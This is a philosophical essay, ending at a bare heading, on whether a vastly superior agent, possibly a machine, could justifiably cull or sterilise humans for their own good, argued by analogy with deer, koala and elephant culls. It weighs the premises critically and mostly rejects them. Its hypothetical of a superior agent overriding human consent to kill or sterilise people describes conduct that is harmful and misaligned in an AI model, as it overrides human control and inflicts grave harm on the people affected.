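# Would a far more intelligent agent be justified in culling or sterilising a less intelligent species for its own good?

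## What is the argument, and what must it show?

Wildlife managers often decide that an animal population has grown too large, and they have two main ways to shrink it. Culling means killing selected members of a population to reduce its size or end their suffering. Fertility control means preventing births by surgery, implant or vaccine, either permanently (sterilisation) or reversibly (contraception). The usual reason is to protect human interests. *Wildlife fertility control*, a short review of the techniques, lists crop losses, damaged infrastructure and disease, and the animals involved range from house mice to African elephants. But managers and hunters also argue that culling can be for the animals' own good, because a herd that outgrows its food will starve, and killing some animals quickly is kinder than letting many die slowly.

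Would that reason also justify a superior agent in culling or sterilising humans? Here, a superior agent is any being as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above deer, such as an alien, a machine or an enhanced human. Suppose it sees people wearing out the soil and water they live on, and works out that billions will go hungry within a few generations. It can prevent most of this by painlessly killing some people now or by making many of them infertile. It wants to spare people from hunger and has no use for their land or meat.

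### The argument in steps

The case for saying yes is a reconstruction, since its parts come from people who were mostly writing about deer and cattle. It runs like this:

1. Left alone, the species will outgrow the resources it lives on.
2. When that happens, its members will suffer greatly.
3. Killing some members or preventing births would avert the suffering at a lower cost than anything else would.
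4. The superior agent knows all this better than the members of the species do.
5. People treat other species in this way, on these grounds, and think it right.
6. No relevant difference between those species and this one protects it from the same treatment.
7. So the superior agent may cull or sterilise the species.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin has already published the animal half of the argument. His *Ethical Implications of Carrying Capacity* (1977) describes what happens after people remove wolves and coyotes from deer country. The deer multiply past what the land can feed and strip it, so that it feeds fewer deer in later years. They grow thin, catch diseases and fight one another for what is left. Hardin concluded that people who keep a herd free of predators "should, if they are humane, pursue a regular program of killing animals". In an interview on the site of The Garrett Hardin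 Society, he said more bluntly that people who refuse to cut back an excess population "are not being kind; they are being cruel". He meant an excess of anything, and immediately asked whether God gives a prize for the largest number of human beings.

Hardin also described the role that the superior agent would fill. *Problem Animals* (2018), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes and attacks a 1979 passage in which he wrote that "It is easy for Homo sapiens to be impartial in managing another species". When deer exceed what their range can carry, "the intelligent human manager" reduces their numbers. Replacing the deer with humans, and the human manager with a more intelligent one, supplies most of premises 1 to 4.

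Premise 6 raises a challenge similar to an earlier, well-known question that the economist Greg Mankiw credited to the philosopher Richard Rorty. If vastly more intelligent aliens landed on Earth to eat people, what could people say to stop them that would not equally protect cattle? The superior agent acts from kindness rather than hunger, but people would still have to name a difference between their own case and that of the animals.

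The argument concludes only that the superior agent is permitted to cull or sterilise the less intelligent species. Hardin's "should" is stronger, and anyone who accepts his reasoning about deer might have to say that the agent does wrong if it does nothing.

### Which premises are factual and which are moral

Premises 1 and 2 are predictions that depend on the idea of carrying capacity, the population size that an environment can support indefinitely. Hardin's fuller definition allows for bad seasons and requires that the habitat lose none of its future capacity, so a range that feeds 500 deer in a good summer might have a capacity of 200. A species can live above capacity for a while by using up resources it will need in later years, and the superior agent believes humans are doing this. Hardin treated capacity as fixed for a deer range that people leave wild, but not for pastures and fish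 ponds, where technology raises it. He granted that Thomas Malthus, who had expected population to outgrow the food supply, went wrong by overlooking this. Premise 1 is therefore much easier to establish for deer than for a species that farms.

The word "overabundant" can also mislead. Managers in Europe apply it to wildlife that exceeds what *Fertility Control for Wildlife* calls the "social carrying capacity", roughly the number of animals that people will tolerate. A deer population can be well over that limit and still be well fed, so calling it overabundant doesn't show that the deer are suffering.

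Premise 3 is only partly a factual claim. A biologist can test whether a vaccine reduces births or whether a smaller herd eats better. But "a lower cost" assumes some way to weigh a death against a winter of hunger, or a forced sterilisation against a famine, and fieldwork does not provide one.

The case grants that the superior agent knows better, but premise 4 does not establish why knowing better should entitle anyone to act. Paternalism is interfering with someone without their consent in order to benefit them. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, quoted in Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, forbids this because it allows people to restrain a person only to protect others.

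Hardin saw that trust is a further difficulty. He wanted administrators to decide case by case when to kill, because he thought the right answer depends on the state of the herd and its range at the time. But he admitted that administrators are fallible and may serve themselves, and that the problem of who guards the guardians has no easy solution. The Blog of the APA essay goes further and denies that humans are impartial about deer, since they always have a stake in the outcome. Greater intelligence might remove the fallibility but would not obviously remove the self-interest, so the argument needs an agent that is honest as well as intelligent.

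Premise 5 is a claim about what people accept, and it is partly right. The Wildlife Society's *Wildlife Management and Conservation and the Animal Rights Philosophy* (2025), a position statement from a professional body of wildlife biologists and managers, accepts the control of animal populations as long as any loss of life is "justified, sustainable, and achieved through humane methods". But it also calls the conflict between this outlook and the animal rights philosophy profound. *Wildlife fertility control* reports that more and more jurisdictions restrict or ban lethal methods, partly because the public wants animals treated more humanely. Even if everyone approved of culling deer, they could be mistaken, and the argument's conclusion follows only if people are right to cull them.

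Premise 6 is a moral claim. The obvious objection is that humans have more moral status than deer, where moral status is the degree to which a being's interests or rights count for their own sake. A defender of the premise has to reply that nothing humans have and deer lack forbids doing to humans what people do to deer.

How much the argument relies on the comparison with deer depends on one's moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to the value of their results, and utilitarianism is the version that counts only welfare. A utilitarian who accepts premises 1 to 4, and who agrees that the gain in welfare exceeds the loss, can reach the conclusion without the comparison. The condition that the gain exceeds the loss is a demanding one, even when only the animals' welfare is at stake. People often cite utilitarianism in support of "therapeutic hunting",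 the killing of wild animals for the health of an ecosystem or the overall welfare of the hunted species, but Nakama (2025), in *Does Utilitarianism Justify Therapeutic Hunting?*, treats that support as still needing examination.

The rights view holds that nobody may harm an individual merely because others would gain more. Hampton et al., in *Compassionate versus consequentialist conservation*, class the animal rights approach with theories that judge an act by whether it follows a moral rule, and note that conservationists have used such theories mainly to oppose killing. Someone who holds the rights view about both deer and humans rejects the practice in premise 5, so the argument gives them no reason to accept its conclusion.

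Many people apply neither theory to every case. They accept that managers may shoot deer for the sake of the herd, but would reject doing the same to humans. Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book, called this position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows people to sacrifice an animal whenever the total benefit to people or other animals is greater than the loss, while strict Kantian limits protect each human being from being used for others. Nozick thought the position gave animals too little. Premises 5 and 6 are aimed at people who hold it, because they already accept the cull for deer and need to explain why they reject it for humans. Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, points out that Nozick was open to extraterrestrials who rank above persons and might warrant different treatment. If such beings exist, they could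 count humans among the "animals".

Nozick also noticed a weakness in arguments of this kind. They can show that two judgments are inconsistent without showing which one to change. Suppose someone enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in the only place to do it, so the swing will smash its skull. If the extra fun isn't a good enough reason to kill the cow, why is the extra pleasure of eating beef? A person who can find no principle to separate the two cases might give up beef, or might decide that swinging the bat was all right after all. Similarly, a reader convinced by premise 6 can accept the superior agent's cull or conclude that people should stop culling deer. Fosl (2007), answering Rorty's question on the site AskPhilosophers, said he already thought that people should not eat beef, partly for the sort of reasons the question brings out.

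### Five versions of the argument

"For its own good" can mean for the good of the individuals whom the agent kills or sterilises, the survivors, members not yet born, or the species as a whole. People also count benefits to other species, though the phrase does not cover them. Descriptions of therapeutic hunting such as Nakama's give both the good of the ecosystem and the good of the hunted species as possible reasons for hunting, which shows how easily people conflate these aims.

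In one version of the argument, culling or sterilisation benefits the individuals the superior agent kills or sterilises, as when a ranger shoots a deer with a broken back for that deer's sake. Each person killed must then be someone whose remaining life would have been worse for them than dying now. Each person sterilised must be better off childless, perhaps because she escapes a dangerous pregnancy or the loss of a starving child. Only this version is paternalism in the strict sense, because the same individual bears the interference and receives the benefit. Hardin did not claim that culling benefits each deer killed. He wrote in 1979 that even if deer fully understood their situation, it would be naive to expect any one of them to seek its own death.

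Control can also be for the survivors' sake, with some animals killed or kept from breeding so that the rest have more to eat. *The Perils of Being Populous*, a review of kangaroo management, describes the typical case. Many kangaroos suffer and die in a drought, so managers shoot some beforehand to reduce the number that suffer. The review criticises this reasoning, counting among the perils the idea that an overabundant species "needs clever humans to save it from harm to itself", and adds that droughts, inevitable or not, are unpredictable. Fewer kangaroos may suffer because the survivors eat better, or just because there are fewer kangaroos, and living kangaroos gain only in the first case. Mill's principle is less of an obstacle to this kind of control, since someone defending it can say that every extra birth takes food from others and that preventing births protects them. The rights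 view is more of an obstacle, at least when the method is killing.

In Hardin's 1979 version of the argument, the beneficiary is what he called "deer-posterity". Thinning the present generation leaves later ones a range that has not been grazed bare. Carrying capacity suits this version best, because it concerns what the land can go on supporting. One complication is that a cull or sterilisation programme also determines which deer will make up that posterity, since the treated animals leave fewer young or none.

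The good in question could also be that of the species itself, which can last or die out. Holism is the view that wholes such as species or ecosystems have a moral claim beyond that of their members. A superior agent that held this view might cut humanity to fifty million because it expected a small population to outlast a large one, even if the members were no happier for it. Conservation has historically had similar aims. Sandler and Palmer observe that it has focused on species, communities and ecological processes rather than on individual animals, and that managing an ecosystem for its animals' welfare generally conflicts with managing it for ecological processes such as predation.

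Control for the sake of other species includes control for human benefit, and one cull can serve both hunters and deer. Hardin argued for culling first from the human interest in venison and then from the interest of the deer, and arrived at much the same policy. But the two aims call for different herd sizes. For the most venison, he wanted the herd close to the size at which it grows fastest. In the textbook logistic model, a herd of size *N* grows by *rN*(1 − *N/K*) a year, where *K* is the carrying capacity and *r* is the growth rate of a small herd. Growth is greatest when *N* is half of *K*. To spare the deer from misery, on Hardin's account, the herd only has to stay below *K*. Any further reduction is for venison, except for whatever margin a careful manager would keep for bad winters.

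A cull can also be meant to benefit an ecosystem. When a man in Galveston shot a cat to protect native birds, the environmental philosopher Baird Callicott judged the shooting wrong by the standards of animal welfare but right by those of environmental ethics, because a whole species was at stake. The Blog of the APA essay recounts the case, and nobody in it claims that the shooting was good for the cat. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes a scenario that puts humans in the cat's position. The aliens in it have no bias against humanity and value lives, ecosystems or civilisations wherever they occur. They might watch humans spread, doubt that they will change, and destroy them early, before they endanger other civilisations and become harder to stop. Such aliens could be entirely unselfish without acting for humanity's own good.

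## Whose good is a species' "own good"?

The claim that a cull is for the deer's own good uses "the deer" to mean first the animals that die and then the animals that live. It treats the deer as though they were parts of a patient. A surgeon can amputate a gangrenous leg for the patient's own good without asking what the leg gains, because the leg has no life of its own to lose. But each deer that a manager shoots had a life that could go well or badly, and feeding the rest of the herd does nothing for it.

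The same problem arises if a superior agent culls humanity for humanity's own good. The cull is literally for humanity's own good only if the people killed gain by dying, or if humanity is something more than its members and gains when some of them die.

### What an individual loses by dying

According to the deprivation account, death harms the one who dies by taking away the good that further life would have held. Boonin (2003) accepts this account in *Robbing PETA to Spay Paul*, an article on whether animal rights rule out spaying cats. He notes that Tom Regan, who wrote the best-known defence of animal rights, *The Case for Animal Rights*, accepts it too. A healthy deer that dies instantly while grazing feels nothing, but it still loses the years it would otherwise have had. A painless method therefore removes only part of what is bad about culling.

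On this account, death harms an animal by as much as the further life it would have had would have been good on balance, and benefits the animal if that life would have been bad on balance. Regan's example is a cat with advanced leukaemia, in severe pain that no treatment can relieve. He assumes that she has no wish to die, because she doesn't understand death, but she wants the pain to stop and only killing her will stop it. He calls this "preference-respecting euthanasia". By his definition, most of what animal shelters call euthanasia is simply killing, since the staff do it to benefit others. When officials in Australia said they were shooting koalas after a bushfire to end their suffering, their claim could be true of some koalas and false of others, so it has to be assessed for each animal.

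Most herds are harder to judge than the sick cat. Suppose that 30 deer in a herd of 100 will starve before spring, that nobody can tell which, and that a manager shoots 30 at random in October. About 9 of those would have starved anyway. They lose some weeks of grazing but avoid a bad death, so the cull may have benefited them. The other 21 would have lived. If the cull frees enough food, the 21 remaining deer that would have starved now survive. In that case, 21 deer have died so that 21 others could live, and 30 quick deaths have replaced 30 slow ones. That could be a good reason to cull, and someone might defend it as a lottery that improves every deer's chances, but the 21 deer that would have lived are worse off than they would have been without the cull.

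### Members not yet born

Treating Hardin's "deer-posterity", the later generations of the herd, as the beneficiary raises what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Contemporary Ethics*, discusses the problem for humans. If a couple stay up to watch a late film, a different sperm fertilises the egg and a different child results, and the effects spread until everyone in a distant generation is someone else. A cull likewise changes which deer mate, and when, so the well-fed deer of fifty years later are not the deer that would have gone hungry without it. They would never have existed without the cull, so it hasn't made any of them better off than they would have been.

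Most people still think it better for future generations to be well fed than hungry, whoever they turn out to be, and Johnson agrees. But if no particular individual gains, it is unclear whose good the cull serves. Johnson answers that it serves the good of the species, which already exists.

### Does a species have interests?

Johnson starts from a view common among philosophers of biology, that a species is a single thing, like an organism whose parts are scattered through space. Species evolve, split in two and go extinct, which a mere collection can't do. He then defines a living entity as an ongoing process that takes in energy and keeps itself organised through feedback, and argues that species fit the definition. On his account, anything alive has an interest in whatever helps it function as the kind of process it is. It doesn't need to be conscious of that interest, just as slander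 wrongs someone who never finds out about it.

An obvious objection is that a species exists only through its members, so its interests must be the sum of theirs. Johnson replies that a person exists only through cells, yet what is good for the person is not the sum of what is good for the cells. He thinks some species even have an interest in predators eating some of their members, because predation keeps the species healthy and in balance with its surroundings. If he is right, the amputation comparison works after all, with the species as the patient and the deer as parts of it.

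Rolston (1995), in *Duties to Endangered Species*, reaches a similar view by considering extinction. When one rhododendron dies, another grows elsewhere, but the extinction of *Rhododendron chapmanii*, an endangered shrub of the American Southeast, would end a lineage millions of years old, which Rolston calls "superkilling". He adds that individual plants have to die for the species to persist, because it adapts to a changing environment through their replacements. He writes that species "do have their own welfare" and that protecting a species matters more than protecting an individual.

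Even if all this is true, it would justify very little culling or sterilising by a superior agent. Rolston is defending a duty not to cause extinctions, and deer that have overrun their range are usually in no danger of extinction. A famine that killed half of humanity would be terrible for people, but about four billion would survive, and the species would probably recover. Johnson says that the interests of *Homo sapiens* would outweigh those of many persons if the alternative were certain extinction. Short of that, he offers no rule for weighing the two, and he is "thoroughly disgusted" by the idea of sacrificing innocent people for the supposed good of the human race. He objects partly because humans have more moral status than deer, and partly because they can understand their situation and choose lives that are good for them and sustainable for the species. He recalls that the Nazis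 also claimed to be protecting the health of humanity, or of their part of it.

Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, examine Johnson's argument premise by premise. They accept that a species is a single thing, but since rocks and Styrofoam cups are too, the argument depends on species being alive. They find the comparison with organisms weak. An organism's parts depend closely on one another, and its genes limit the states it can be in. A species holds together much more loosely and can evolve in almost any direction. Johnson can widen the definition of life to include species, but the wider the definition, the less reason there is to think that everything alive has interests.

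Sandler and Crane also ask what a species' interests would be. A wolf does well by running with its pack and avoiding injury, but the species *Canis lupus* has no pack and no body to injure. The best answer they can find is that a species does well by having a large population, lasting a long time and being able to adapt. Johnson wrote in an earlier book that a species also has an interest in fulfilling its nature in its individual members, but they think he confused the good of the species with the good of its members.

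Their answer makes it harder to justify culling a species for its own sake. If numbers are part of a species' good, a cull harms the species, and the manager must show that it will last longer or adapt better in return. Hunger isn't part of this standard, so a human species of ten billion underfed people that lasted a million years would be doing better than one of fifty million contented people that lasted half as long. A superior agent that wants to spare people hunger out of pity is acting for the sake of individual people, even if it claims to be acting for humanity.

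Sandler and Crane add that having interests is not enough to make something matter morally. Someone can agree that sunlight is good for an oak and still ask why anyone should care about the oak. If Johnson's argument worked, it would apply equally to *E. coli*, and the interests of the human species would have to be weighed against those of perhaps trillions of other species.

John Basl's objection starts from natural selection. Weedkiller seems bad for weeds, although weeds feel nothing. Many environmental philosophers explain this by saying that selection has given organisms ends of their own, namely survival and reproduction. Basl's *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* argues that this explanation can't be limited to single organisms. Selection may act on groups too, so a beehive or an ant colony might have ends. But he thinks selection is unlikely to act on whole species, so holists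 can't use it to explain how a species has a good of its own. Basl later became more sceptical. Dunnington's *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a review of Basl's 2019 book of the same name, explains that by the same reasoning corkscrews have a welfare, since people selected them for a purpose. Basl accepts this and concludes that having a welfare doesn't by itself give a thing moral status.

The critics have the stronger case, mainly because nobody has described a good for species that is separate from the good of the members and worth killing members for. Extinction can still matter. On the Free Range Podcast, Ronald Sandler agrees that killing the last few birds of one kind seems worse than killing the same number of common pigeons, even if the birds have the same capacities. One explanation he offers is that the world loses some of its diversity. That loss could be bad without being bad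 *for* the species.

A simpler view is that a species' good is just the average or total good of its members. The lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* attribute this view to the philosopher Paul Taylor. The choice between average and total matters for culling, which can raise one while lowering the other. Suppose four deer have lives worth 8, 8, 2 and 2 on a scale where anything above zero is worth living. The total is 20 and the average is 5. If a manager shoots the two worst-off deer, the average rises to 8 and the total falls to 16. The manager could truthfully report that the average deer is now much better off, even though no deer has gained anything and two have lost lives worth living.

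### Is spaying a cat for the cat's own good?

Boonin found that fertility control isn't much easier to defend than culling, even though it kills nobody. An animal charity had asked him for money, arguing that spaying and neutering pets would prevent more suffering than campaigning against factory farms. A utilitarian who accepted the charity's figures would have to donate. But Boonin opposes factory farming because he thinks it violates animals' rights, and he began to worry that spaying violates them too.

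On Regan's theory, an animal has rights if it is the "subject of a life", which means roughly that it has a mental and physical identity that lasts over time. He argues that normal mammals aged one or more qualify. Each has a right to respectful treatment, so nobody may harm it just because that would have the best total consequences for everyone. Boonin applies this to spaying a cat called Fluffy. Her owner takes her to a frightening place, where a vet cuts open her abdomen under an anaesthetic that occasionally kills. She risks infection and bleeding, and may feel sick and disoriented for days. Regan would certainly object if a company did this much to her to test a shampoo. Preventing unwanted kittens is a far better reason, but it still concerns other animals rather than Fluffy, so Regan's theory implies that spaying her is wrong.

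Boonin dislikes this conclusion and spends much of the article looking for a way around it. The most direct way would be to show that spaying benefits Fluffy enough to be paternalistic, like a rabies injection. Spaying reduces the risk of breast cancer, but the veterinary manual he consulted doesn't list this as a reason to operate, the protection disappears in dogs spayed after two and a half years of age, and neutering males brings no comparable benefit. Spaying also prevents pregnancy, but cats seem to find pregnancy and birth fairly easy. He makes an exception for female bulldogs, because breeders have given bulldogs heads so large that birth can be dangerous. Even if the medical benefits were greater, they would be the wrong justification. People who support spaying think that the suffering it prevents in other animals is a good enough reason, and Regan's theory would still imply that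 it isn't.

Regan thinks that killing a cat with leukaemia respects her preferences, even though she doesn't understand death. Boonin doesn't think this reasoning extends to spaying Fluffy, because an animal in agony plainly wants the pain to stop, but nobody knows whether a well-informed cat would undergo surgery for the sake of other cats. If we assume that Fluffy would, we can justify all sorts of harm to her in the same way. Boonin also rejects the argument that spaying her is justified because she is better off spayed in a good home than unspayed on the street. By that reasoning, a researcher could take in strays and do anything to them that left their lives no worse than before. A superior agent could not justify sterilising people in this way either, by pointing to the plentiful food it had given them.

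Another reply is that every animal, including the kittens, has a right not to be conceived into a wretched life. If so, someone's rights may have to be overridden whatever the owner does, and Regan has two principles for such conflicts. Under the miniride principle, short for "minimise overriding", people should override the rights of the few rather than the many when everyone would suffer comparable harm. Under the worse-off principle, people should override the rights of the many instead when the few would end up worse off than any of the many would otherwise be. A litter of kittens outnumbers one cat, and a wretched life is worse than an operation, so Regan's principles seem to favour spaying.

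Boonin doubts that such a right exists, because if people respect it, there is never anyone who had it. Also, most strays' lives are hard but not worse than nothing, and if the kittens' lives were that bad, the owner could leave Fluffy alone and kill the kittens at birth. Finally, Regan's principles apply only to someone who will violate a right whatever they do. An owner who doesn't spay Fluffy violates no right, because it is Fluffy who conceives the kittens, and she can't violate rights either, since a cat is not a moral agent. Regan uses the same point to explain why people have no duty to save sheep from wolves.

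Human parents, unlike cats, are moral agents, so they could violate a child's right not to be conceived into a wretched life, if children had such a right. Regan accepts a duty to help those whose rights other agents threaten, so a superior agent would then have an argument for sterilising people that a pet owner lacks for cats. The agent would still have to show that the children's lives would be worse than never existing, which is a much stronger claim than that they would be poor or often hungry.

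The philosopher Evelyn Pluhar defended spaying by arguing that people acquired a duty to deal with the results of domesticating cats and taking them into their homes, just as parents must stop a barely pubescent child from having children. Boonin replies that taking on responsibility for someone can turn an optional act into a duty, but can't make a forbidden act permissible. A man who adopts a sick child may be obliged to buy the child medicine, but the adoption doesn't entitle him to sterilise the child. And parents who keep a twelve-year-old from becoming pregnant do it for her sake. A superior agent that appointed itself humanity's guardian would acquire duties to people, but no new permission to harm them.

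### The infant and the detonator

Having rejected all these replies, Boonin suggests amending Regan's theory. In one example, an infant is about to step on a button that will set off a bomb and kill you, and you can stop him only by killing him. Most people think you may, even though the infant is innocent, but Boonin notes that the philosopher Michael Otsuka disagrees. One explanation is that stepping on the button would be wrong if the infant were a moral agent who understood what the button did, so others may prevent it as long as the harm they do is proportionate to the harm they avert. Similarly, a dog breeder does wrong if he produces more puppies than he can place in good homes. Fluffy can't make sure that her kittens will be cared for, so it would be wrong for her to have them if she were a moral agent, and people may therefore spay her.

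Boonin calls this only a sketch, and it leaves unclear what harm the operation prevents. He has already argued that the kittens would probably have lives worth living, so it is hard to see how Fluffy would harm them by conceiving them. The harm could fall on existing cats, which would have to compete with the kittens for homes, but he doesn't say so.

His proposal covers "relevantly similar humans" as well as animals, so a superior agent could try to use it. The agent would have to show that a particular couple would do wrong by having a child, that sterilisation was the only effective way to stop them, and that the harm to them was proportionate. Many couples can make sure that their children will be cared for, and the proposal gives no reason to sterilise them. It supports culling even less, because a hungry deer that eats grass another deer needs is not doing anything that would obviously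 be wrong if it were a moral agent, and a hungry person eating dinner is not obviously doing wrong either.

### Who gains from a sterilisation?

A superior agent that kills someone for the survivors' sake has to defend trading one life for a benefit to others, because the killing is not paternalistic towards the person killed. Sterilisation is less clear-cut, because the person survives and may benefit. A later book chapter on spaying, summarised in Faunalytics' *Exploring The Ethics Of Spay And Neuter*, allows people to limit breeding only when this serves the animals themselves rather than the human community. The chapter rejects surgery on this basis because of the harm it can do, but would accept non-invasive methods that don't lower an animal's overall quality of life or deprive it of nurturing relationships. The phrase "the animals themselves" leaves open whether each sterilised animal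 must benefit or only animals in general.

When a superior agent sterilises a woman, the children she would have had lose nothing on the deprivation account, because they never exist to be deprived. For the same reason, they gain nothing by avoiding hunger, so sterilising her to save them from famine doesn't benefit them. If anyone benefits, it must be someone who exists anyway, such as a neighbour with more to eat, a child she already has, or the woman herself if another pregnancy would have endangered her.

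## Do people cull or sterilise animals for the animals' own good?

The argument's fifth premise is that people already do to other species what the superior agent would do to humans, and for the same reasons. In April 2025 marksmen working for the government of Victoria, in south-eastern Australia, shot hundreds of koalas from helicopters, and the government said this spared them a slow death. From 1967 to 1994 the managers of Kruger National Park in South Africa killed about 500 elephants a year because they thought the park had too many, but they did not claim that the elephants were better off dead.

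### The koalas of Budj Bim

On 10 March 2025 lightning started a fire in Budj Bim National Park that burnt 2,200 hectares. It destroyed much of the canopy of manna gum, whose leaves are one of the main foods of the park's koalas. Koalas can't outrun a fire, and those that survive may have burnt feet and airways scorched by hot air and smoke. Victoria's Department of Energy, Environment and Climate Action (DEECA, 2025) reports that its teams assessed 2,219 koalas from the ground and the air, and killed 48% of them.

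DEECA considered each koala individually, with assessors judging its physical state and behaviour against set guidelines, often from less than 30 metres away. If a badly hurt koala could not be reached on foot, the department saw only two options: shoot it, or leave it to "deteriorate and die slowly and painfully". Staff had also tried to help the koalas survive by bringing suitable leaves into the burnt area and putting out troughs of water. They recorded no koala eating the leaves, and the troughs attracted foxes but no native mammals.

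This is close to Regan's example of the cat with leukaemia. It is unlike shooting deer at random in October, because the assessors tried to pick out the animals that were suffering and left more than half of the koalas alive. DEECA says that the koalas it killed had severe injuries and burns, and also that many were unlikely to survive because their food had suddenly gone. The second reason is weaker because it relies on a forecast. A koala with burnt lungs is already in pain, but some of those expected to starve might have found leaves elsewhere.

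DEECA adds that later veterinary assessments found the overall welfare of koalas in the burnt area had "significantly improved". This is weak evidence that the shooting helped any koala, because killing the worst-off animals raises average welfare anyway, as it did with the four deer.

Georgie Purcell, a member of Victoria's upper house, asked for an independent review in May. The Parliament of Victoria's *Koala management* (2025) records her accepting that many of the koalas faced a slow and agonising death unless someone intervened. She objected to the method. A marksman in a helicopter can miss, or wound a koala without killing it. Nobody could check a female's pouch before firing, so a joey might have been left to die in its dead mother's pouch. Purcell also complained that only one wildlife vet took part in the operation and that the public heard almost nothing about it.

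In October, the upper house debated a petition for an inquiry. In the transcript, also titled *Koala management* (2025), Jacinta Ermacora defended the government, saying that an independent wildlife ethicist had reviewed the plan and that officials had briefed animal welfare groups, including the RSPCA, five times. Another member, Nick McGowan, said that officials had recovered only 14 of the 1,061 koalas shot, and that not all of those 14 were dead. In 2026 he gave a lower figure. If either figure is roughly right, nobody knows how quickly most of the koalas died, which matters because the only purpose of shooting them was to prevent suffering.

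Ermacora said that people could reach only 13% of the burnt area on foot, but McGowan said that officials had described 13% as *in*accessible. If McGowan was right, ground teams could have reached most of the area, looked in the pouches and used gentler methods than a rifle.

Critics also blamed people for the koalas' situation. Blue gum plantations surround the park, and koalas that live in them have to move when companies harvest the trees. Humane World for Animals' *Update aerial shooting of koalas in Victoria's Budj Bim National Park* blames plantations and habitat destruction for decades of koala suffering. Sarah Mansfield of the upper house argued that when koalas are crowded into shrinking patches of habitat, one fire can kill a large share of them. Her colleague Melina Bath put more weight on natural booms and busts, and wanted more deliberate low-intensity burning to prevent severe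 fires.

The government's own forestry and land policies may have helped put the koalas in danger. That doesn't change what was best for a koala with burnt lungs, but it does make the government look less like an outsider who came to help. Similarly, a superior agent that had confined humans to a corner of the planet could not cite their hunger there as though it had played no part in causing it.

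The upper house agreed in October to consider the petition, but the motion didn't set up an inquiry. According to the Parliament of Victoria's *Koala management* (2026), McGowan was still asking the government in June 2026 to publish a report on the state's koalas that it had commissioned and received about a year earlier. A parliamentary inquiry into later fires did recommend reviewing how the department responds to wildlife after a fire, according to the Australian Veterinary Association's *Inquiry into the 2026 summer bushfires across Victoria releases final report* (2026).

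### Kruger's elephants

The managers of Kruger, which covers about 19,000 square kilometres of north-eastern South Africa, believed it could support around 7,000 elephants. Each year they counted the elephants from the air, set a quota and killed enough to keep the population between 6,000 and 8,000. Espley, who runs the safari company Africa Geographic and opposes a return to culling, puts the total killed at 14,629. The managers stopped culling in 1994, after angry confrontations with animal rights and animal welfare groups.

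The figure of 7,000 had little scientific basis. Espley reports that Sam Ferreira, the park service's large-mammal ecologist, traces it to rules for stocking land with livestock. Ferreira cites other estimates of 2.1 to 5 elephants per square kilometre, depending on habitat, which would mean roughly 40,000 to 95,000 elephants across the whole park.

After the culling ended, the population grew to more than five times the supposed limit. The African Elephant Specialist Group gives 8,064 elephants for 1995, in its database entry *Kruger National Park*, and 12,427 for 2006. The park service estimates about 39,390 for 2025, with a range of 35,468 to 43,312. The population has stayed above the limit for three decades and kept rising, though this could still be a temporary overshoot.

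Ecologists disagree about whether the park has been damaged. The plant ecologist Eugene Moll describes places where elephants have smashed the mature marula trees and impala have eaten every seedling. Ferreira replies that Kruger as a whole has more woody cover than ever, though some areas have lost trees. He also thinks that the park's founders mistook an unusually wooded landscape for a normal one, because ivory hunters had killed most of the elephants and a cattle plague had killed many of the antelope that eat saplings. Jeanetta Selier of the South African National Biodiversity Institute says that trees died at the same rate during the culls as before them. If she is right, the culls met their target for elephant numbers but did not slow the loss of trees, which was the target's purpose.

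### Lötter's four options

The South African philosopher Hennie Lötter wrote *The Ethics of Managing Elephants* in the mid-2000s, when Kruger was reviewing its elephant policy. He examined four options for managers who have decided that a park has too many elephants, and found something wrong with each.

Managers could imitate nature by closing artificial waterholes. Lötter thought this worth trying, although he saw no convincing evidence yet that it limited numbers. A harsher way to do so, also proposed, was to shoot calves between four and eight years old, on the grounds that a severe drought would kill them first anyway. Lötter objected that their mothers and the rest of the herd would suffer greatly.

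Moving elephants to another reserve leaves them alive, so he preferred it to culling, but his description of it is grim. A helicopter flies low over the herd while someone darts the oldest cow, so that the confused younger animals stay near her. The drug takes six to ten minutes to work. The elephants wake in a steel compartment, where people sedate them and prod them with electric shocks. After hours on the road, they arrive in a place where they don't know where to find food or water. Some have been separated from close relatives that were feeding elsewhere when the helicopter came. Other reserves also wanted only about 60 elephants a year, and would eventually fill up.

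Early trials of elephant contraception used hormones that made cows seem ready to mate when they weren't. Bulls harassed the cows and drove them away from their calves, some of which died, and the researchers stopped the trials. A later vaccine, made from proteins in pig ovaries, makes a cow produce antibodies that keep sperm from fertilising her eggs. At Makalali, a private reserve with about 60 elephants, no vaccinated cow had calved since the project began, and the researcher who knew each elephant individually saw no change in behaviour.

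Lötter considered vaccinating elephants against pregnancy clearly more ethical than culling them, but he had doubts. The vaccine could hold a population steady but not reduce it from nearly 12,000 to 7,000. A cow that doesn't conceive comes into heat about every 15 weeks, instead of once in five to nine years. Young cows learn to be mothers by helping with other cows' calves, so a herd with no calves for years might produce incompetent mothers.

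He compared culling to killing in a just war, where the interests of a whole community can override those of individuals. He allowed it only under these conditions:

1. The elephants pose a serious and imminent threat to the diversity of the natural world.
2. Every less drastic option has failed.
3. Managers decide fairly, with convincing evidence, and account for their decision in public.
4. Trained teams kill as quickly and humanely as they can.
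5. They kill no more elephants than they must, and take whole herds so as not to leave traumatised survivors.
6. They remove the carcasses, because elephants recognise and react to their dead.
7. They consider sparing certain animals, such as those that researchers have come to know.
8. Conservation benefits from the meat, hide and ivory, but these are never the reason for the cull.

Kruger's culls had broken at least the fourth condition. For a time the teams used a drug that paralysed elephants without making them unconscious, so any elephant that a marksman didn't immediately shoot in the brain suffocated while conscious. Sparing the young also caused harm. In Pilanesberg National Park, young males orphaned by culling killed more than 40 rhinos and two tourists between 1992 and 1997, until managers brought in six older bulls to keep them in check.

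The just-war comparison also makes clear that Lötter does not claim culling is good for the elephants that die, since soldiers do not shoot enemies for the enemies' own good. He thinks the welfare of ecosystems outweighs elephants' interest in living out their lives, and he says he reached this conclusion with "a deep sense of sadness".

He also wrote that humans do far more damage than elephants and "should apply similar standards" to themselves, including limits on human numbers. But he wanted people to set those limits themselves, by ethically acceptable means. He did not recommend a human cull, because he held that humans have higher moral standing than elephants on account of their more complex minds, behaviour and societies.

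### Vaccines and waterholes

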